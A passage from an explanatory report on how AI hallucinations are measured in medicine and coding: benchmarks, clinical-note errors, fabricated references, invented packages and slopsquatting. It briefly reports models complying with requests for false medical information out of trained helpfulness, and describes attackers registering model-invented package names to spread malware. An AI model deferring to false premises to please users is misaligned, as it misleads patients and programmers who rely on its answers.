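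When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 led in health and Claude 4.1 Opus led in software engineering. Newer models have overtaken both, but the result is still a reason not to choose a clinical model by its overall score. Jackson and colleagues consider the 600 questions published with version 1 too few for reliable results by domain, so that set doesn't help much with the choice either.

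### Same name, different denominators

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed the number. OpenAI told the magazine that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Five days later, Artificial Analysis published its figure of 51% for the same model.

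Different questions and denominators could easily explain the gap between 4.2% and 51%, which is too large to come from noise of a few points. On an easier test, a model might get 92 of 100 questions right, give false answers to four and decline the other four. Its hallucination rate would be 4% as a share of all questions but 50% by Artificial Analysis' formula, which counts only the eight questions it didn't get right.

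Other studies use other denominators. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about the share of generated statements that are false, and the 27% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment was a share of unanswerable questions. Ranking models by rates from different studies is therefore meaningless unless the rates are converted to the same denominator, and even then the questions may differ in difficulty.

### What a closed-book test leaves out

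AA-Omniscience covers a narrow part of what people do with these models. Its largest omissions are search, long answers and the use of supplied documents. Its questions are in English, and many of its sources come from the United States and Britain. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set were about facts first published in 2025, so it barely tests for outdated knowledge.

A model that can search can look up an answer instead of guessing or declining. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may work well with search tools, because it can recognize when to use them. GDPval-AA, another Artificial Analysis test, gives models web search and a computer to work on, then has a panel of other models compare their work in pairs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the usual Elo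 formula means it would win about 44% of their direct comparisons. So GPT-6 Astra produced slightly worse work with tools, despite its much lower closed-book hallucination rate. However, GDPval-AA measures the overall quality of the work, so a polished report containing a false statement could still win.

Long answers can fail by leaving something out, which a test with one-line answers can't detect. SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which coding agents answer questions, penalizes missing facts. GPT-6 Astra scored 62% on it in September, against 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, because it omitted key facts more often. HealthBench, a medical counterpart, contains 5,000 health conversations and grades each reply against criteria written by physicians.

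GDP.pdf tests models on supplied documents, with 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional material. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion for its task, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 31% of attempts in September. The other 69% could still be mostly right, because each task has about 13 criteria. A model that met each one 91% of the time, independently of the rest, would get a similar score. The judge sees the answer and one criterion at a time but never the document, so it could miss an invented detail that no criterion covers.

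MLCR-AA is a smaller test of the same kind, with 60 questions on long, fragmented medical records. Two of three judges must agree that an answer is complete and that nothing in it contradicts the record. This would catch a summary that denied a penicillin allergy listed in the record. It might miss a plausible symptom that the patient never reported, because nothing in the record would contradict it.

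## What do models get wrong in medical answers and records?

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to compare notes with consultations, sentence by sentence. This kind of comparison can find a symptom the patient never reported, which a judge that looks only for contradictions can miss. Researchers have also counted errors when models answer medical questions, read records that already contain a falsehood, and supply references. The errors differ considerably between tasks.

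### Notes and summaries

Asgari and colleagues used transcripts from PriMock, a set of mock primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and sequences of steps, each on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers counted a sentence in the note as hallucinated if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

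| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Judged major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Average per note (calculated) | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note (calculated) | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The hallucination and omission rates have different denominators, and the transcripts are nearly four times as long as the notes. Per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations, and major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. Omissions are also harder for a doctor reading the note to catch, because there is no strange sentence to question.

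The average note had 29 sentences. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent.

The taxonomy divides the 191 hallucinations into four types. Fabrications were the most common, with 82 cases. Another 56 were negations, such as a note that denies a symptom the patient reported. In 33 cases the model mixed up the context, and in 20 it gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations occurred most often in the plan, the part of the note that lists prescriptions, tests and follow-up. Asgari and colleagues report 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for the symptoms. These are probably percentages of all 191 hallucinations, because as percentages of the major ones they would add up to only about 37%. If so, nearly half of the major hallucinations were in the plan, where the next doctor is most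 likely to act on them.

The overall rate is an average of good and bad designs. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, 28% of all those in the study, compared with nine for a structured prompt without the extraction step. A later prompt asked for all important negative findings and told the model to write "unknown" where information was missing. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from four to one. The fall in omissions is fairly convincing, but the fall in hallucinations could easily be due to chance. If the two prompts were equally good, five independent errors would still split at least as unevenly as four to one in 37.5% of cases.

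Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that the average human-written note contains at least one error and four omissions. By those estimates, the model makes fewer errors than doctors and about as many omissions. The comparison is rough because different graders assessed the human notes and the model's.

Summaries of clinical trials seem to fare worse. For *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) took 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes from a public registry. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote separate summaries of every trial for doctors, patients and insurers, 1,800 in total. Williams instructed the models to write 150 to 200 words and use only information from the trial record.

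A single human grader scored only 51 of the 1,800 outputs. On a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), the average was 2.29 for numerical accuracy and 2.73 for statistical claims, but only 1.55 for unsupported claims. Williams does not convert this into a percentage, but for 51 whole-number scores to average 1.55, between 23 and 37 must have been 1s, so between 45% and 73% of the graded summaries clearly went beyond the record. A typical unsupported claim might be a sentence on how the drug works, which could well be true.

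A small language model scored all 1,800 summaries by estimating whether the trial record implied each sentence. Unsupported sentences should lower these scores, but the scores had essentially no correlation with the human scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Either the model was too weak for long trial records, or the 51 human judgments, all made by one person, were too noisy for a useful comparison. In both cases, the large sample adds almost nothing to what is known about unsupported claims, the most common fault.

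### False statements already in the record

A model can summarize a record perfectly and still pass on a dangerous error, if a person put the error there. Omar, Sorin and colleagues studied this problem in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. As *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the design, they ran 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.)

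The falsehoods came from three sources. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, and they selected 140 health myths from public forums. The third source was 300 short invented cases. A neutral prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated. Ten other prompts presented the same material with a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority.

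HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models given a neutral prompt accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 runs. The rate was 46.1% for claims in discharge notes and 8.9% for claims from social media. Several models accepted an altered note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. A patient who did that instead of going to an emergency room could die.

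Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that models treat confident medical language as true by default. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two sets differ in more than tone. Forum myths are widely known, and the training data probably contain many rebuttals of them, whereas the false line in a discharge note was new and surrounded by many correct ones.

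The fallacy prompts test the effect of wording more cleanly, since the claim stays the same. Adding that many people supported the statement cut acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%. Acceptance rose when the prompt said that a senior clinician confirmed the statement, or that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, calls the general pattern paradoxical, because most of the fallacies made models more suspicious. The pattern is less odd if models learned from ordinary text, where "many people believe" often comes just before a correction and a senior doctor's endorsement usually accompanies sound advice. Such cues are useful on the open internet but nearly worthless in a hospital, where correct and incorrect entries are written in the same professional style.

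Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. One medical model, MediPhi, scored 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. The measure counts missed falsehoods but not false alarms, so a model that flagged every statement as false would also score 0%.

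The neutral prompt at least told these models to look for errors. A model asked to summarize the discharge note gets no such instruction, and a faithful summary would include the sentence about cold milk. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study would have marked that sentence as correct, because they checked notes against the transcript. Tests therefore need to check separately whether a summary matches its source and whether it is factually correct.

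*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 4,695 cases with falsehoods planted in conversations or in questions about case reports. The researchers had a language model rewrite realistic medical dialogues so that each led toward an error. In one, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, the assistant blames stress, and the user then asks how best to rest. The model under test has to contradict that earlier reply, which is presented as its own, and send the user to emergency care. In a question about a case report, the user asks for the patient's "CRHI", an invented tumor index. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 29.1%, and the highest was 59.0%. Every model had trouble with fabricated data and nonexistent guidelines.

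These hallucination rates are the fraction of grading criteria that the models' answers fail, not the share of answers containing a falsehood. Each case has about four criteria, and another language model judges which of them an answer meets. For the invented index, one of the three criteria requires the answer to discuss kidney function, so a model that correctly rejected the index but didn't mention the kidneys would have a 33% hallucination rate on that case without having stated anything false. Since every case contains a trap, the rates also don't apply to ordinary conversations. Sixty physicians checked the cases and the criteria, but not the models' answers.

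### Wrong answers to medical questions

Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones on seven tasks in medical reasoning and information retrieval. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. Their test statistic implies that if each general-purpose model were paired with each medical one, the general-purpose model would do better in 27 of the 28 pairs.

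The medical and general models differ in more than medical training, so the gap between them doesn't show that this training does harm. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found a similar pattern and cautions against that conclusion, because its medical models also differed from the general ones in generation, scale of training and overall ability. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* made a fairer comparison, between MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B, a general model of the same size. Three physicians reviewed the answers to each question and rated 15.4% of the medical model's answers as inaccurate, against 18.5% of the general model's. Medical training appears to help a little, though less than using a much larger and newer model.

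Kim, Jeong and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than gaps in knowledge.

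This counts against the view that hallucination is mainly missing knowledge. The improvement from reasoning is stronger evidence than the physicians' labels, because a grader sees only the answer. A model that doesn't know how quickly a drug takes effect will make what looks like a mistake about timing. Writing out intermediate steps adds no facts to a model's weights, yet it removed at least three-quarters of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. The model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed for those questions.

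Models can make errors even when the prompt contains the information they need. In Asgari and colleagues' experiment with the structured prompt and no extraction step, the model had the whole transcript but still wrote nine unsupported sentences in 25 notes. HLTH (2026) describes an informal test with a similar result. Several models attributed a patient's dry cough to the blood-pressure drug enalapril, although the cough had begun before the first dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even after stating the correct order of events. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of this class of drug, so the error may have come from too strong an association rather than too little knowledge.

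*When helpfulness backfires* found that models often complied with requests for false medical information even when they had the knowledge to see that the requests made no sense. The requests treated a drug's brand name and generic name as different medicines. Post-training that rewards helpfulness is a more likely cause than a gap in the training data.

These results are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' bound, which concerns arbitrary facts and leaves room for other sources of error. Kim, Jeong and colleagues' tasks relied heavily on reasoning, which is probably why reasoning errors dominated. A test of obscure facts, such as AA-Omniscience, would mostly reveal gaps in knowledge. A doctor can fill those gaps by supplying the missing fact, but can't fix a reasoning error that way. Extra steps don't always help either, since extracting facts first made Asgari and colleagues' notes much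 worse.

Many patients use these models through custom chatbots rather than a hospital's system. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can publish a customized version of ChatGPT. They gave 1,500 of them a clinical scenario from a medical examination dataset, five times each. Between 25% and 30% scored below 0.8 out of 1 for factual accuracy. This is not a hallucination rate, because an automated method assigned the scores and a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean an answer was false. A chatbot's accuracy score had almost no correlation with how often people used it (−0.03). Ratings are even less useful for finding an accurate chatbot, because 91% of the chatbots had none.

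### Invented references

References are the easiest of these outputs to check. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, turned off web search and asked three models for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. Two experts then searched four databases for all 300 references, without knowing which model had produced each one. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from orthopedic guidelines into questions and left search available.

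| Model | Web search | References | With any error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 100 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | Off | 100 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | Off | 100 | 73% | 50% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Available | 2,736 | 51% | 7% |

These studies don't show that search caused the low figure in the last row, because they used different models, topics and graders, and Bernstein and colleagues did not record when ChatGPT searched. They also counted an article as fabricated if it was missing from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, so their 7% may include some real articles. Only 8% of the replies had a completely correct list of references.

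Seifi and Seyfi's prompt told the models not to fabricate references, but also demanded exactly ten per topic, all from 2020 or later. A model that could recall only six had to invent four or return fewer than ten. This resembles Naboulsi's finding that asking for citations sharply raises fabrication in post-trained models. Errors also clustered by topic. Grok-4 got all ten references on raised pressure in the skull right but fabricated nine of the ten on brain monitoring, so the 100 references per model carry less information than 100 independent ones would.

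Of the fabricated references, 54% had no identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article), compared with 26% of the others. Checking for an identifier isn't a reliable test, though, because three of the 85 fabricated references had one that led to a real publication.

A model can answer correctly and still give unsound references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 reached expert level on a postgraduate orthopedic examination, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, and these appeared with both correct and incorrect answers. Bernstein and colleagues note that even an accurate reference may not support the claim it is attached to. They did not check for this, so the 49% of references they found fully correct is an upper limit on the share a doctor could use.

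*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chat tool it tested except OpenEvidence gave invented references. OpenEvidence is built for medicine and may look references up in existing collections instead of generating them.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in published biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones. Only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, but the share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Language models may not account for the whole increase, because fraudulent paper mills and deliberate misconduct can also produce fake references.

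### Old models and human graders

All the main results in this section come from models that now have successors. These include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3, as well as GPT-4, which Ogundoyin and colleagues identify as the model in Asgari and colleagues' study. None of the studies tested the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models. Medical benchmarks can also become outdated quickly. One tests whether models can recognize hallucinated medical answers, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu* page already lists it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

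Today's leading models would probably do better on most of these tasks, but how much better is unknown. The results for small models may stay relevant longer, because a hospital that can't send records to an outside company may choose a model it can run on its own computers.

Human grading has limits that newer models won't remove. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded medical answers. Most panels had five members or fewer, usually from a single specialty. Many researchers wrote their own scoring rules, and the studies often listed the graders' subjectivity as a limitation. An answer rated safe in one study may therefore not be rated safe in another.

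Graders are most reliable when they can compare an output with something definite. Seifi and Seyfi's two experts gave the same score to 286 of 300 references, with a kappa of 0.91 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Checking a note against a transcript is nearly as concrete. Judging whether advice is correct is harder, and agreement between graders is weaker evidence that they are right, because two doctors who learned the same guideline may both approve advice that a newer guideline has replaced.

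The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study called an error major if it could have changed a patient's care. These ratings are predictions, because the consultations were mock ones, with no patients to follow. Kim, Jeong and colleagues surveyed 70 clinicians, and 91.8% reported having encountered a medical hallucination. That figure does not measure how often hallucinations occur or how often anyone acts on them.

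Rare errors are the hardest to measure by hand. If a tool makes a potentially fatal mistake in one of every 1,000 notes, graders would need to check about 3,000 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If those notes were as long as the ones Asgari and colleagues studied, they would contain roughly 87,000 sentences. That is nearly seven times as many as 50 doctors checked for that study, which Asgari and colleagues believe was the largest manual evaluation of its kind.

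## What do models invent when they write code?

Many of the things models invent in code cause errors, whereas a person has to check a clinical note against the transcript to find an invented symptom. No error occurs when code works properly but its description is false.

### From packages to behavior

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary bugs by whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without replacing what the program relies on. A wrong boundary in a sorting function is a bug, because the algorithm is real and a small correction fixes the code. An import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because that module does not exist and the debugger would have to replace it.

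In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) match invented libraries, functions and parameters to the errors that Python raises, but invented behavior raises no error.

| What the model invents | Example | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Package or module | Importing `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` | Python stops at the import |
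| Function | Calling `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, which Java does not have | Java's compiler rejects the program; Python would stop on reaching the line |
| Parameter | Passing a function an option it does not accept | Python usually raises a type error; JavaScript ignores extra arguments |
| Behavior | Claiming a guarantee that the hardware does not give | The code runs |

Python looks up a function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so an invented function in a rarely used part of a program can go unnoticed for a long time. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a related error, in which the model calls a real function on the wrong kind of object. Calling a function that existed only in an older version of a library produces a similar error message, although the model did not invent the function.

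Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, on Python tasks that require libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of responses, depending on the model and the set of tasks, ended in the kinds of error that invented features cause. This is only a rough count of inventions, because it includes type errors with other causes, such as adding a number to text, and misses false claims about behavior.

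When asked for code that shares data between processor cores without the usual synchronization, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B made up a quotation from Intel's manual saying that this was safe, then wrote a data buffer that relied on it. Synchronization faults depend on timing, so the program could pass its tests and fail much later.

Dasu and colleagues collected this example in a test of 17 open-weight models on 270 requests that no code can satisfy. Some requests named a fictional package, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The models wrote ungrounded code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In most of the rest they gave a legitimate answer, such as correcting a misspelled package name. About two-thirds of the hallucinated responses contained no warning. In another 19%, the model warned that something might not exist or be possible but supplied the code anyway.

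Of all the hallucinated responses, 47% would fail visibly when the code tried to install, import or call something, and 43% would run silently, with a false claim as the only sign of a problem. That split depends heavily on the mix of requests. Mathematically impossible tasks led mostly to silent failures (80%), while requests involving fictional packages and features led mostly to visible ones. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that did have solutions, which are closer to ordinary work. The models hallucinated in 70 of 1,547 responses to these requests. About three-quarters of the 70 would fail visibly and 11% would run silently, though the sample is small.

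From the smallest models to the largest, the hallucination rate fell from 84% to 32% of responses for theoretical impossibilities, but only from 88% to 61% for nonexistent packages and features. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, wrote code for all 22 of the fictional JavaScript and Rust packages. The difference fits Kalai and colleagues' distinction between arbitrary facts and facts that follow a pattern. Many textbooks explain why no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will halt, but there is no way to infer from a plausible package name whether anyone has published it.

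In these cases the user supplied the false name, much as Lu and colleagues planted falsehoods in medical conversations. The rates therefore measure how often models go along with a mistaken request, and are weak evidence of how often a model invents a package on its own.

### Package hallucinations in 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, measured how often models spontaneously invent software packages. The study covered 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. Half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

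The researchers took package names from install commands because an import statement does not reliably identify the package behind it. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. They then checked every name against lists from the two main registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the commercial models, all versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript.

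Outdated knowledge, confusion between languages and misspelling each explain at most a small share of the Python package names that models invent. Of the 76,489 distinct invented names, only 133 belonged to packages that had since disappeared from PyPI. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, and nearly half differed by six or more.

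Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared every time in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. The temperature settings may have contributed to the repetition. In the main experiment, the researchers generated code at a temperature of 0.7 but asked for package lists at 0.01, which makes a model's answers nearly identical from run to run.

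When asked directly, three of the four models tested could distinguish real package names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. They evidently had information that they did not use when recommending packages. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar inside models that answered questions they should have declined.

Spracklen and colleagues then tested three remedies on two small open models. For retrieval grounding, they added to each prompt five statements about real packages that might suit the task. For self-refinement, they prompted the model to check whether its packages were valid and, if it answered no, to generate a new response, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on 560,000 of the earlier responses after removing the invented names.

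| Share of recommended packages that do not exist | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval grounding | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names the most, but it also seriously damaged the models' ability to write code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests, DeepSeek's first-attempt success rate fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The scores may have fallen because the training examples ended in lists of package names rather than code. Spracklen has since worked on an unlearning method that targets the invented names more narrowly.

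### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November, Churilov checked the package names in them against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds. A name counted as hallucinated only if no such package existed when the model produced it.

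| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of generations | Refusals | Share of generations without refusals (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

The first rate divides the invented references by all references to packages. Spracklen and colleagues also used packages as their denominator. The second rate is the share of all responses that contain at least one invented reference. It is closer to what a programmer would experience, but its denominator includes responses that mention no package.

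GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by the first rate and best by the second, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the prompts. A refusal mentions no packages, so it lowers the second rate without changing the first. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.4-mini drops to third by the second rate. This correction is rough, since the refused prompts may have differed from the rest. Churilov also counted an empty response or the word "none" as a refusal, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized a gap in its knowledge.

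Earlier versions of the paper wrongly listed 26 correct import names as shared hallucinations. In Python, a package can have one name in the registry and another in the code. A programmer installs `opencv-python`, for example, but writes `import cv2`. Looking up the import name in the registry can therefore make correct code appear to contain a hallucination. Churilov now removes such cases using a table of common import names, but keeps on the list any name that a model also told the user to install, because the installer would look for that name.

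The table covers only about 1,157 import names, so some correct imports of rarer packages probably still count as errors. This could inflate the Python rates, which ranged from 4.4% to 6.0% of mentions, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% for JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues had found a higher rate for JavaScript than for Python.

Standard-library modules can also cause false alarms, because they come with the language and need not appear in any registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting them as invented raised Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points in tests of small models. The error probably didn't affect the 2024 figures much. Churilov's earlier versions used Spracklen and colleagues' package lists, and none of the names they flagged was a standard-library module.

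Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024. That is plausible, but the two studies are not fully comparable, even though they used the same prompts. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the models for lists. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of 4.8% is far below the 21.7% average for open-source models in the 2024 study, but DeepSeek V3.2 is also much larger than those models. None of the results cover the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, or agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

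All five models invented 104 of the same package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all the invented references. Over half of the 104 are a single edit away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials, which call packages by informal names. If so, changing one company's post-training would not remove the common source.

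### When someone registers an invented name

If a model invents a package, trying to install it normally just fails. But anyone can publish on PyPI or npm, the registries do not review a newcomer's first upload, and installing a package can run its code. If someone has published malware under the invented name, the installation succeeds without an error. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that checking whether the package exists no longer helps once someone has published it.

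Registering package names that models invent is called slopsquatting. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls that Seth Larson suggested the word in a conversation between them in April 2025. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an earlier case in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. This shows that an invented name can attract real traffic, though some of the downloads may have come from automated systems rather than programmers following a model's advice.

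On April 30, 2026, a day after privately reporting the shared names to security teams, Churilov accidentally published the list, and it stayed public until November. Because of this mistake, Churilov could study how often anyone registers these names. If publication attracted registrations, people should have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

Within about six months, 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others had been registered, or roughly 1% of each group. In the main comparison, which matched names by length and how often models produced them, 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 others had been registered. This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, and few people may have seen the list, since the archive containing it had been downloaded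 20 times.

At least one of the 25 registrations contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers and defenders sometimes register names too, so the 1% figure is not the rate of attacks.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. These names are dangerous to recommend, but the overlap does not show that attackers chose them by studying language models. Attackers have long used near-misspellings of popular packages, and a model may produce the same ones independently.

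Coding agents add to the risk because they may also fetch resources other than packages whose names a model has invented. The OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* describes this problem.

### Invented upgrades and advice to do nothing

Models can also get the version wrong when the package is real. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* gave seven models the names and current versions of about 37,000 software components from business applications and asked which version to use. The models had no access to a registry or a list of known vulnerabilities. Sonatype sells a tool for choosing safe versions, so it has an interest in showing that models need one.

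Older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, recommended nonexistent component versions in about one case in four. The best newer models did so in about one in 16. Over the same period, the share of components for which models recommended no change rose from about 17% to 33%. Sonatype argues that newer models invent fewer versions partly because they recommend no change more often. The three most cautious models left 800 to 900 Critical or High vulnerabilities in components they advised keeping.

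According to Sonatype, 93–95% of the advice to change nothing concerned components with no known vulnerability. That advice covered about 12,000 of the 37,000 components, so it left a vulnerable component in place in roughly 600 to 850 cases. Some of those had no safe upgrade available. Most of the advice therefore did no harm, but some of the remaining vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code remotely.

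When a model recommends keeping the current version instead of saying "I don't know", its answer reads like a considered recommendation, and the programmer isn't prompted to look the component up. Sonatype's prompt may have encouraged this because it required a target version, a confidence level and a rationale every time, and repeating the current version was the easiest way to supply a version without inventing one.

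Sonatype's figures leave the overall effect on security unclear. In one passage, about 5,300 Critical or High vulnerabilities remain after a team follows all of Claude Sonnet 3.7's advice, compared with 4,100 for Claude Opus 4.6. Another passage gives totals of 10,830 to 14,325 for what appears to be the same measure.

Sonatype also gave its lookup tool to GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, and tested it on 397 difficult components. Nano invented versions for 88.9% of them without the tool and 6.8% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 invented versions for 32.0% without the tool. The sample exaggerates Nano's improvement because Sonatype chose more than half of the components from cases Nano had already got wrong. The results support looking versions up, but Sonatype didn't give the larger models the tool, so the experiment can't show whether a small model with a lookup tool would match a large model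 with one.

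## Why do models keep giving superseded advice?

When models specify library versions in Python code, they usually choose releases from well before their knowledge cutoff. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow. The models favored a small set of popular releases that predated each model's cutoff by 9 to 31 months. Among the tasks where a model specified versions, 37–56% included at least one version with a publicly catalogued security vulnerability. In 72–91% of those cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain most of these choices.

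### How an old answer survives training

Pretraining mixes documents from many years. A guideline from 2012 may appear in textbooks, lecture notes, patient leaflets and hundreds of later papers, while its 2024 replacement appears in only a few places. Suppose 900 passages in the training data give the old dose of a drug and 100 give the new one. A model that matches its training data well will complete an undated sentence about the dose with the old figure about 90% of the time. Pretraining does not reward a model for preferring the newest document, because the task is to predict every document as written.

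In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 for the titles of systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organization that pools the evidence on medical questions and often updates its reviews. The older the review, the more often its title tended to appear. This doesn't prove that repetition makes models give outdated answers, but earlier research has linked how often a text appears in training data to how well models memorize it.

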